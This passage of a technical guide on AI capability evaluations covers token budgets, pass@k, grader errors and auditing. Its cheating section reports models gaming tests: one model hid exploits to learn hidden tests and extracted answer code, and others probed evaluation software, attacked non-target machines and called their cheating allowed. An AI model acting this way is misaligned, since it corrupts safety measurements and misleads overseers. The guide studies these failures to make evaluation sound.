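For example, a tester might run one task five times with a cap of 50 million tokens and see three runs succeed, after 1, 4 and 20 million tokens. The success rate is then 20% at a cap of 2.5 million, 40% at 10 million and 60% at 50 million. Averaging the success rate at each cap over all the tasks gives pass@1 as a function of the budget. For pass@k at a budget of *t* tokens, the tester counts the runs of each task that succeeded within *t* tokens and puts that count into the standard estimator.

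Estimating a model's score at a small budget from a longer run assumes that the model would have worked the same way under the tighter limit, which may be wrong if the software displays the remaining budget. The resulting curve of score against budget also can't fall, because a model that finds the right answer and then replaces it with a wrong one still gets credit. The curve therefore can't show any harm from working too long.

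Runs with different caps need more care, because averaging whichever runs are available at each budget can hide later successes. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, the curves for three older models average 15 runs up to 10 million tokens but only five from there to 100 million. Suppose 6 of 15 such runs succeed by 10 million tokens, including one of the five long runs, and one more long run succeeds later. The average is 6/15 at 10 million and 2/5 at 100 million. Both equal 40%, so the curve looks flat even though one of the four long runs still unsolved at 10 million later succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, also works here. It multiplies the share of runs still unsolved at 10 million (9/15) by the share of continuing runs that stay unsolved (3/4), giving 45% unsolved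 and a success rate of 55%.

### Seven benchmarks beyond their usual budgets

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), is the broadest measurement of these curves. The researchers tested three versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three of OpenAI's GPT-5, all released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also added earlier AISI data from two hacking benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models. The first benchmark was a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks with a cap of 50 million tokens, and the second was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with a cap of up to 100 million.

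Each model made five runs at every task. When a run's history passed 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary written by the model, so that the run could continue beyond the amount of text the model can read at once. On the five main benchmarks, the model could submit up to 999 answers in a run, and the experiment had two versions, with five runs per task in each. In one version, the software only confirmed that it had saved each answer. In the other, it told the model whether the answer was correct and ended the run at the first correct one. The agent software was deliberately simple, and better software could raise the scores.

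The researchers then compared the score at a typical published budget with the score at their own cap. The table gives the average gain and its spread across models. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget, because the budgets grew by very different factors.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
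| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 100 | 16M | 30M | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

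On FrontierMath, the spread in gains across models is almost as large as the average gain, so one model's gain is a poor guide to another's. With only 12 tasks, a single problem can also move a score by eight points. TerminalBench scores rose little because the usual budget was already close to the cap, so the budget grew by only 37%. The gain per tenfold increase in budget, extrapolated from that 37%, is larger than on Humanity's Last Exam.

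The table's starting point also explains an apparent conflict with AISI's July 2026 summary, *More compute, more capability*, which reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens. The table starts from the upper end of the published budgets, by which point the models had already made most of that gain. A developer who capped software tests at 1 million tokens would have missed that improvement.

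McFadyen and colleagues judged whether a curve had flattened from its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

slope at the cap = [*S*(cap) − *S*(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

A model's score counted as having plateaued if it rose by less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this rule, all ten models were still improving on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million tokens, as were all six on TerminalBench at 10 million and three of five on The Last Ones. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On HealthBench, every model had plateaued within the usual 16,000 tokens.

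A few runs can change how the rule classifies a curve. One point per tenfold increase in budget is 0.3 points per doubling, so on the capture-the-flag tasks, two late successes among a model's 355 runs are enough to classify its curve as still rising. On FrontierMath, a plateau in either version of the experiment means that none of 60 runs succeeded in the second half of the budget. By the rule from the last section, that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.9%, or a slope of about 16 points per tenfold increase, so a flat curve from so few runs is weak evidence that the model has reached its limit.

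### Resubmission and feedback

Allowing more than one answer per run raised scores on all five main benchmarks. The next table compares the first answer with the best result by the end of the run, and gives the share of no-feedback runs that used all their tokens.

| Benchmark | Gain without feedback | Gain with feedback | Runs that used the whole budget (no feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 5.3 points | 7.5 points | 5.8% |
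| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 | 1.9% |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 | 34.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 | 7.9% |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 | 0.0% |

Feedback had a statistically significant effect on eventual success only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, models achieved 90% of their total gain within three submissions. On Humanity's Last Exam they needed 12 or 13, which looks more like working through a list of candidates than careful revision. The researchers had removed the multiple-choice questions to stop models from guessing their way through the options.

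Such feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see whether an attack worked, but not for a novice asking about a laboratory procedure. The 25-point gain on Humanity's Last Exam greatly overstates what the novice would get from the model.

Even the version without feedback is generous, because it counted a run as solved if any of its answers was right, although neither the model nor its user would have known which one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks, though not on SWE-Bench Pro. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. A small pilot suggests that having a second language model choose among the submitted answers could recover much of this loss on some benchmarks. Allowing more answers also gives an unreliable grader more chances to approve a wrong one.

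The last column of the table shows that the token budget rarely ended a run, except on TerminalBench. The software also stopped a run when another model judged three or more consecutive answers to be equivalent. This rule ended 92% to 100% of the unsolved runs on FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench. A flat curve on these benchmarks may therefore mean that the model could not produce a new answer, or that the rule stopped it before it did. To cite a plateau as evidence of inability, a developer has to show that nothing else in the setup caused it.

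### One long run or several short ones

A tester with a budget of 10 million tokens for a task can use them all in one run or divide them among ten runs of 1 million each. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two options using logs from the same set of long runs. They counted a short run as successful only if the long run had succeeded within the first tenth of its budget.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one of ten short runs | Total budget at which ten short runs pull ahead |
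|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9M–10M |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5M–10M |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23M–30M |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |

On the three benchmarks where the model uses tools, splitting the budget helps only when each short run is long enough to make progress. Some tasks require a minimum number of tokens. AISI reports that no model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so three runs of 10 million would have scored zero, as would three hundred. This limits what pass@k can establish about a persistent attacker, because more attempts don't help when the cap is too low for any run to succeed.

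The largest gains from splitting came on the two question-answering benchmarks, where users would find it hardest to benefit because they have no test to pick out the right answer from the ten. The HealthBench figures are also partly an artefact of how the researchers converted its continuous scores into successes and failures. They split the scores at the median, so a single run succeeds about half the time by construction, and the best of ten noisy scores will usually be above the median.

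On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from splitting the compute budget into many short runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 did better with one long run. A tester who chose many short runs for older models may now be using the weaker option.

### Late successes and their cost

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, joint work with Irregular from March 2026, had reported similar findings about hacking. Each organisation ran its own private tasks with limits far higher than usual (50 million tokens per run at AISI and 1,000 turns at Irregular). About 8% of AISI's tasks could be solved with 50 million tokens but not with 10 million. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so every further gain of that size took twice as many tokens as the one before.

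In a hypothetical example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, possibly crossing a capability threshold used for safety decisions. AISI's actual samples were large enough to show that success rises with budget but too small to estimate the rates precisely, and AISI couldn't fully separate the model's contribution from that of the agent software.

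Runs at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from under $1 to about $20 for most challenges and approached $100 for a few harder ones. At $10 a run, five runs of each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550 per model. Costs can rise quickly for harder tests, but they are not a good reason to set a low token limit for tasks like these.

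An attacker who pays for failures as well as successes cares about the expected cost per success, which also depends on the token cap for each run. AISI and Irregular found that this cost falls and then rises as the cap increases. For example, suppose that in ten runs of a difficult task at $1 per million tokens, four succeed after 4, 6, 7 and 8 million tokens, a fifth succeeds after 40 million, and the other five never succeed. The cost per success is $40 with a cap of 4 million tokens, about $18 with a cap of 8 million, and $53 with a cap of 40 million, because the highest cap adds only one success while the five failed runs each use 40 million tokens.

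| Cap per run | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3M | 0 | $30 | none |
| 4M | 1 | $40 | $40 |
| 8M | 4 | $73 | $18 |
| 50M | 5 | $315 | $63 |

A low cap stops runs just before they would have succeeded. In the power-electronics experiment, doubling the budget cut the energy used per solved task by a factor of eight to fourteen. With a high cap, most of the compute goes to runs that made a mistake early and never recovered.

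AISI suggests choosing the budget at the lowest point of this curve, so that evaluators don't overestimate what a success costs. That suits an attacker who can retry freely and wants to save money, but it is less suitable for ruling out a capability. In the example, the success rate is still rising when the cost per success has more than tripled, and an attacker with one valuable target may be willing to pay that much. If the evaluation has many tasks, the cap with the lowest cost per success across the whole set may also be too low for the hardest tasks, which probably matter most for a capability threshold.

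### Newer models and older cut-offs

Until late 2025, extra budget rarely changed a hacking result. Agents lost track of what they had done or could not recover from a mistake, so more tokens only prolonged failed attempts. A model that can recover can use the extra tokens, so a fixed cap lowers its score more. On the capture-the-flag tasks, the newer of two models almost always had a score that rose more steeply with budget once it had begun to succeed. McFadyen and colleagues found the same tendency on FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but little or none on the other three main benchmarks.

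Longer tasks make the problem worse because they need more tokens. For each task, AISI compared the time human experts need with the fewest tokens any model used to solve it. Tasks that took experts ten times as long needed roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks distinguish the newest models from earlier ones.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues for separating two reasons that performance rises with compute. More compute can improve a model's chances on a task of fixed size, for instance by allowing extra checks. But larger tasks also take more tokens because there is more to do, as when writing a longer program. If task size explains most of the rise, the model doesn't need unusually high spending to succeed, and its cost may stay small compared with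 the wages of the human it replaces. A low compute cap would then understate what the model can do at a cost many attackers could afford.

The choice of cap also changes how fast AI seems to be progressing. AISI tracks the *time horizon* of models on hacking tasks, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, used a cap of 2.5 million tokens and estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two months later, AISI reported that, for models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with a cap of 50 million. For the best models, the larger budget raised the estimated horizon from about 2 hours to 14. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that difference equals about 13 months of progress. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because, as of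 May, the longest task in the set took experts 12 hours, and only six took eight hours or more.

AISI keeps the small 2.5-million-token cap for its trend line, though it says this understates what models can do. A constant cap makes results from different years comparable, and without the cap the newest models succeed too often for anyone to calculate a horizon. Even under the cap, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time. Newer models often solve a given task with fewer tokens, so on an old and easy set of tasks a fixed cap can affect them less than it affected earlier models. The understatement grows only while the evaluation still contains tasks that the model could solve with more tokens.

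A developer with an old cut-off has a harder choice. Suppose it set the 50% threshold in 2024 and tested with 2.5 million tokens, when no model gained much from a larger budget. Keeping that cap preserves the comparison with earlier models, but the test may now miss a dangerous model. Raising the cap gives a better estimate of the danger, but part of any jump in the score will come from the new budget, and somebody in the company may argue that the old cut-off no longer applies. Rerunning the older models at the new cap would show how much of the jump is due to the budget. The developer needs to change the cut-off only if it had set it high or low to allow for the old cap. If the cut-off stands for a level of human skill, a larger budget doesn't change its meaning.

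Some comparisons between models hold across different budgets. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched open models, which anyone can download, with earlier closed models of similar ability, and the matches were the same at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A fixed token cap can be high enough to rank models but too low to determine whether one of them is dangerous.

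### Choosing the cap

A tester can start by piloting the harder tasks with a token cap well above the usual one. AISI found that recent models made good use of 10 to 50 times the typical budget on hacking tasks, so merely doubling the usual cap may reveal little. The limits on turns and time have to rise with the token cap, or one of them will end the runs first. The software should also summarise earlier turns, since a model whose context window is full can't use its remaining tokens.

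The next step is to look at how the failed runs ended. If many reached the limit while the model was still making progress, the score reflects the limit. If the model stopped early or kept repeating the same steps, raising the limit alone probably won't help, though better agent software might.

The tester then compares the slope at the cap with the distance to the threshold. Suppose ten runs of each of the 40 hypothetical tasks give a success rate of 37.5% at 5 million tokens and 40% at 10 million. The slope is 8.3 percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens, and a straight line would reach the 50% threshold at about 160 million tokens. But only ten of the 400 runs succeeded between 5 million and 10 million tokens, so the slope is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from about 4 to 15 points, so even if the line stays straight, the crossing could be anywhere from roughly 50 million to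 3 billion tokens. AISI lists forecasting high-budget results from cheaper runs as an open problem. The estimate is enough to show that a cap of 10 million is too low for a confident rule-out, but only longer runs can narrow the range.

Testers have often dealt with this by raising the budget until the score stops improving. METR (2026) describes this practice, which it used for its own software tasks, and points out that it gives no answer when the curve never flattens. The cap then has to be based on what the attacker in the threat model can spend, and the number of tokens that buys can vary widely between models. AISI estimated that a run of 100 million tokens on its network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker with $1,000 could therefore afford 11, 21 or 840 runs, respectively. A token cap that matched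 a small criminal group's budget when the developer wrote its policy may be far below what the group can afford a year later, so the policy should state the budget in money and convert it to tokens at current prices.

Attackers have limited time as well as limited money. An attacker inside a guarded network may have only hours before somebody notices, so a run that takes 42 hours would be of little use to them. Zero Energy had automated protection but no human defenders, so the models faced no penalty for taking longer. For a stealthy attacker, time should limit the run before money does, while a group that can work offline on a copy of the target's software may have weeks.

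After the evaluation, the developer can publish the whole curve along with every limit that could have ended a run. Few do so. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published accounts of evaluations on these benchmarks and found that 69% did not report a token limit and 77% did not report a time limit. METR also describes fixing a target score and finding the smallest budget that reaches it. Applied to a safety threshold, this method gives the budget at which the model crosses the cut-off, which the developer can compare with the budget each kind of attacker could have. If the model never reaches the cut-off, the developer can report the largest budget it tried and the slope of the curve at that point.

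## Checking the grader and correcting for its errors

So far we have assumed that the grader marks every run correctly. If it instead wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred, the hypothetical model's pass@1 barely changes, from 31.3% to 31.9%, but its pass@100 rises from 74.9% to 90.8%. Each extra attempt is another chance for the grader to pass a failed run, so a grader that is accurate enough for pass@1 may be far too lenient for pass@100.

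### How grading errors reach the score

Two numbers describe a grader's accuracy. *Sensitivity* (*q*₁) is the share of true successes that it marks as successes, and *specificity* (*q*₀) is the share of true failures that it marks as failures. A run goes down as a success if the model succeeded and the grader noticed, or if the model failed and the grader passed it anyway. The recorded success rate is therefore

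*q*₁*p* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *p*)

If a grader has perfect sensitivity and 99% specificity, the recorded rate is 0.307 for a task with a *p* of 0.3 and 0.01 for an impossible task. The table shows the scores that three imperfect graders would give the hypothetical model, assuming their errors are independent across runs.

| Score | Perfect grader | Specificity 99%, sensitivity 100% | Specificity 100%, sensitivity 90% | Specificity 95%, sensitivity 90% |
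|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 31.3% | 31.9% | 28.1% | 31.6% |
| Pass@10 | 59.3% | 63.2% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Pass@100 | 74.9% | 90.8% | 74.7% | 99.9% |

At 99% specificity, the ten impossible tasks cause nearly all of the rise in pass@100. The chance of at least one false pass in 100 failed runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63.4%, so these tasks add almost 16 points to the score. The same grader also moves the point where the model crosses the threshold, because it raises pass@4 from a true 48.6% to a recorded 50.7%.

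A grader needs a specificity of about 99.95% to keep the chance of a false pass on an impossible task below 5% over 100 attempts. At that specificity, it wrongly passes about one in 2,000 failed attempts. To establish this directly, a tester would have to run the grader on about 5,800 known failures and see it reject every one.

Missed successes lower pass@k less, and the effect shrinks as *k* grows. A grader that misses one success in ten takes 3.1 points off pass@1 but only 0.1 off pass@100, because a model that can solve a task will usually solve it more than once in 100 attempts, and the grader only has to mark one of those successes correctly. For all-k success, the relative error grows with *k*, because a single missed success makes the whole series count as a failure. The same grader cuts the model's measured all-10 success from 8.7% to 3.0%.

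The grader in the last column of the table passes one in 20 failed attempts and rejects one in ten successful ones. These errors almost cancel at pass@1, so a tester who checked only that the grader's average agreed with a human's would have approved it. At pass@10, the same errors leave the score nearly 16 points too high.

### Correcting the recorded rate

If the tester knows the sensitivity and specificity, rearranging the formula recovers the true rate:

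*p* = (recorded rate + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. Since nobody knows a judge's error rates in advance, they estimate them from a *calibration sample*, a set of answers that both people and the judge have marked. The sensitivity is the share of the *m*₁ answers people marked correct that the judge also marked correct, and the specificity is the share of the *m*₀ answers people marked wrong that the judge also marked wrong.

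Those estimates have errors of their own, which the correction passes on. Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate *θ* as

[*V* + (1 − *θ*)² *q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *θ*² *q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)²

where *V* is the variance of the recorded rate. They compute *V* as if every answer were an independent draw, so a tester with several runs per task should use the variance for repeated runs instead. The divisor makes a poor judge expensive. If sensitivity and specificity add up to barely more than 1, the judge is little better than a coin toss and the uncertainty becomes enormous.

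Suppose the judge in the table's last column grades ten runs of each hypothetical task. People also label a calibration sample of 100 successes and 100 failures, and the judge grades 90 of the successes and 95 of the failures correctly. The correction brings pass@1 from 31.6% back to 31.3%, but the standard error on these 40 tasks rises from 1.5 points with a perfect grader to 2.9. About half of the corrected estimate's variance comes from the calibration sample, and more runs will not reduce that half.

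In simulations with a test set of 1,000 answers and 200 calibration labels, Lee and colleagues found that 95% intervals built on the raw score almost always failed to contain the true rate, except at a few rates where the two kinds of error canceled. Intervals from the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time. They then tried the method with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. The raw scores were biased for all six models, and the correction brought the bias close to zero, but the intervals were still 18 to 27 points wide.

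Lee and colleagues also work out the best ratio of failures to successes in the calibration sample, which is roughly (1/*r* − 1) × √[(1 − *q*₀)/(1 − *q*₁)], where *r* is the recorded rate. If a judge passes 5% of runs and its two error rates are equal, people should label 19 failures for every success. Since the tester doesn't know the error rates at the start, Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten of each kind first and using those to plan the rest.

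A tester with a fixed supply of human labels could also have people grade the runs without using a judge. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity must be right at least 85% of the time for calibrating it to give a more precise estimate than human grading alone, even if it can grade unlimited runs for free. At 90% accuracy, the judge is worth using only if the true success rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they measured on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark. Human grading has the advantage when success rates are close to zero, as they often are in dangerous-capability tests.

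### Correcting pass@k

The correction works on per-run rates, so the tester has to apply it to each task before computing pass@k. Reversing the order can increase the error. In the table's last column, the recorded pass@10 is 74.9%. Putting that figure into the formula as if it were a per-run rate gives 82.2%, which is further from the true 59.3%.

If the grader has perfect sensitivity, the true chance that a run fails is the recorded chance of failure divided by *q*₀, so the chance that *k* runs all fail is the recorded chance that they all fail divided by *q*₀ᵏ. At 99% specificity, the standard estimator finds on average that 36.8% of groups of ten runs contain no recorded success. Dividing by 0.99¹⁰ gives 40.7%, and so the correct pass@10 of 59.3%. A task with no recorded successes gets a corrected pass@10 of −10.6%. Replacing such negative values with zero before averaging would push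 the score up. If the sensitivity is below 1, the tester can put each task's corrected rate into the plug-in formula, which then needs many runs per task to keep its bias small.

Raising *q*₀ to the power *k* also magnifies any error in estimating it. With 100 labelled failures and a true specificity of 95%, the estimate could easily be 93% or 97%. For the judge in the last column, an estimate of 93% would give a corrected pass@10 of 48.4%, below the threshold, and an estimate of 97% would give 67.8%, above it. At 100 attempts the correction becomes unusable. If a grader's specificity is 99% but is estimated at 98%, the correction turns a recorded pass@100 of 90.8% into 30.6%, although the true value is 74.9%. For large *k*, the only practical remedy is a grader that almost never passes a failed attempt.

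### When errors cluster by task

The correction also assumes that every failed run is equally likely to be graded as a pass. On agent tasks, grading errors often come from the task itself. For example, one test might accept a hard-coded answer, and another might reject every solution because a file is missing. Running such a task again repeats the same error.

Suppose the grader is perfect on 39 of the hypothetical tasks and passes every run of one impossible task. Ten runs of each task produce 275 true failures on average, of which the grader passes ten, so its overall specificity is 96.4%. The recorded pass@10 is 61.8%, which is 2.5 points too high. A tester who assumed that the errors were scattered across all the tasks would divide the recorded failure rate by 0.964¹⁰ and report a pass@10 of 44.7%. This correction would move the score to the wrong side of the threshold. Checking pass@1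 wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the same correction gives exactly the right answer for pass@1.

A task whose test rejects every solution looks impossible no matter how many runs the tester makes. If four of the ten impossible tasks were broken in this way, leaving them out would raise the hypothetical model's pass@4 from 48.6% to 54.0%. No statistical method can tell a broken task from a hard one when every run on both has failed, so somebody has to inspect the task.

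Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether the answer is right. Under this assumption, their correction remains valid when the new model succeeds more often than the models in the calibration sample, a change that biases several competing corrections. But it fails if the judge accepts a larger share of the new model's wrong answers. This could happen if a stronger model writes more convincing wrong answers, or finds a flaw in a test that weaker models missed. A specificity measured on last year's model would then be too high.

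### Counting runs in which the model cheated

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did this to METR's tests in June 2026. METR's *50% time horizon*, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task at which a model has an even chance of success. It works like the 80% horizon that AISI uses for hacking tasks. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, testers first estimate how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying professionals to do it. They then run the model six times on each task, fit an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts success from the human time, and find where the curve crosses 50%.

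For these tasks, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests, and on another task it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested on the same agent software. It calculated the time horizon in three ways:

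| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each treatment assumes something about what Sol would have done without the shortcut. Counting the runs as failures assumes that it would not have solved the tasks honestly, which probably understates its ability, since a model may cheat on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes treats finding the answer key as equivalent to solving the task. Dropping them is fair only if Sol was as likely to cheat on tasks it could solve as on tasks it couldn't. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. That is why the interval reaches 11,400 hours, or more than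 five years of full-time work.

The intervals don't account for the choice of how to treat disputed runs, which changes the estimate by a factor of at least 24. The test suite makes this worse because it has so few long tasks that a few disputed runs can greatly shift the upper end of the curve. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, and METR regards any horizon above 16 hours as unreliable.

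METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. It relied instead on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that Sol was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. Transformer points out in *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* that at 11.3 hours, Sol would be about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. The other two treatments would put it far ahead of both, so even its rank is unclear. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

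AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that every model checked, including Sol, attempted to cheat on AISI's hacking tasks. Some searched the internet for solutions, and some attacked machines that were not the target or probed the evaluation software for the answer. According to figures in The Decoder, the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%. AISI found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat.

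These are attempts, and most may not have led to a false pass. AISI staff read transcripts by hand for every capability result they publish, and to their knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated a published score. But even a low rate of undetected cheating could greatly inflate pass@100. If a model tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs at an impossible task, and one in ten of those attempts both worked and escaped notice, the recorded pass@100 for that task would be about 72%.

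Evaluators need to read transcripts because models don't reliably report their own cheating. In AISI's experiments, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often presented it as allowed. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI found most of its cases by having a second language model read each run. Staff revised this monitor several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on cheating they had already found by hand to see how much it missed. That test can't show how often the monitor misses kinds of cheating nobody has noticed, so AISI treats the cheating rates it reports as lower bounds.

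### Scoring refusals

A refusal creates the same difficulty as a run with cheating, because it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. On OpenAI's 60-question test of tacit laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 65% when OpenAI counted refusals and partial, cautious answers as failures, and 83.8% when it counted them as successes, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Refusals later took GPT-6 Astra across the 80% cut-off on the same test.

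The gap implies that the model declined to answer fully on 18.8% of the questions. Two other treatments are possible:

| Treatment of refusals and cautious answers | Score |
|---|---|
| Failures | 65.0% |
| Random guesses among the four options | 69.7% |
| Left out of the score | 80.0% |
| Successes | 83.8% |

If the model had done as well on the questions it refused as on those it answered, it would have scored almost exactly at the cut-off. There is no strong reason to expect equal performance, because the questions a model refuses are likely to be the most dangerous ones, which may be harder or easier than the rest.

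OpenAI reports both scores to avoid underestimating the model. Counting refusals as successes suits a rule-out, which needs an upper bound on capability. The 83.8% score is weak evidence for a rule-in, because nearly a quarter of the answers it credits are refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) shows that GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex also passed 80% only when refusals were included.

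Inconsistent scoring can also create a false trend. In the chart published with the GPT-5.6 results, GPT-5.4 looks much weaker than the models next to it because OpenAI hadn't adjusted GPT-5.4's score for refusals. The better solution is to get the missing answers by testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI gave SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, what it calls a "railfree" version of Sol for its biology tests.

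### What audits of tests and judges have found

In January, METR (2026) revised its suite of 170 time-horizon tasks. It removed 15 and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring had errors, or a model could easily game the test. Of the 53, 13 needed only a new estimate of how long the task takes a human. METR redefined the other 40, so it rewrote or discarded almost a third of a suite on which it had already published results for 33 models.

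METR also added 73 tasks. In the new estimates, GPT-5's time horizon rose by 55% and that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, though most estimates stayed within the old intervals. METR attributes the changes mainly to the different tasks and to random noise between runs, so we can't tell from them how much the faulty tasks had affected the estimates.

OpenAI found faults in one of its tests that can make a model look weaker than it is. Until mid-2026 it used a set of 20 research and engineering problems that had each delayed one of its own projects by at least a day. The best score any of its models had reached by March was 8.33%, and OpenAI counted the set among its evidence that GPT-5.4 Thinking was below the High level for AI self-improvement. By July it had retired the set, after a review found that some of the problems could not be solved under the test's conditions. Even a model above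 the High level would fail those problems, and its failures would be counted as evidence that it was below that level.

An audit may also find that the reference labels are wrong. OpenAI tests whether a language-model monitor can tell from a model's written reasoning that the model is misbehaving. GPT-5.4 Thinking appeared harder to monitor than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, so staff read the cases in which the monitor and the official grader disagreed. In one group, the model often openly used a hint in its reasoning, and the monitor flagged it. The grader checked only the final answer and found no effect of the hint, so the flag counted as a false alarm. OpenAI concluded that much of the apparent decline might come from this mismatch, and dropped both groups until it could repair them. Human labels in a calibration sample can mislead in the same way if the labellers and the judge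 define success differently.

A test can also be too easy to pass even when it works as designed. METR found that agents' performance dropped substantially when it scored their work as a whole instead of using an algorithm. Whether this drop reflects a grading error depends on the threat, since an attacker's code can be untidy as long as it runs.

### Auditing a grader

The audit should start before the model runs and focus on the errors that change the score most. Auditing can add time to an evaluation. METR's runs should in theory take about a day, but repairs, restarts and reviews of suspicious runs stretch an evaluation to at least one or two weeks.

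1. Test every task with known answers. A correct solution has to pass, and an empty submission and a plausible wrong one have to fail. SEC-bench Pro, a test of finding flaws in browser software, builds in a check of this kind: the model's attack must crash the vulnerable version of the program, and the testers also run it on repaired versions to make sure it didn't trigger some unrelated bug.

2. Decide how to count cheating, refusals and broken tasks before seeing any scores. Otherwise the choice may follow the result that somebody prefers.

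3. Read every recorded success on the hardest tasks. With 99% specificity and ten runs per task, the 20 hardest tasks in the hypothetical evaluation produce about seven recorded successes, two of them false. Reading seven transcripts and correcting those two brings pass@10 from 63.2% to within a tenth of a point of the truth. METR also uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs on all tasks, and several people review each flagged run.

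4. Have people label a random sample of the remaining runs without seeing the grader's verdict, and spread the sample over many tasks. Then weight the labels by how the tester chose them. Suppose the grader recorded 120 successes and 280 failures. Reviewers read all 120 successes and find six false ones, then read 40 of the failures and find two missed successes. Each failure they read stands for seven, so the grader missed about 14. Its sensitivity is 114/128, or 89%, and its specificity is 266/272, or 98%. Without the weights, the figures would be 98% and 86%, which nearly reverses the picture.

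5. List the errors by task. If they cluster, repair or remove the task and regrade every model that took it. If they are scattered, apply the correction to the per-run rates and include the calibration sample in the interval.

6. Report the score under each defensible treatment of the disputed runs. If the treatments fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, close the loophole or use a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and run those tasks again.

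7. Repeat the audit for each new model, starting with any task that earlier models always failed and the new one suddenly solves.

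## Deciding whether a score crosses a threshold

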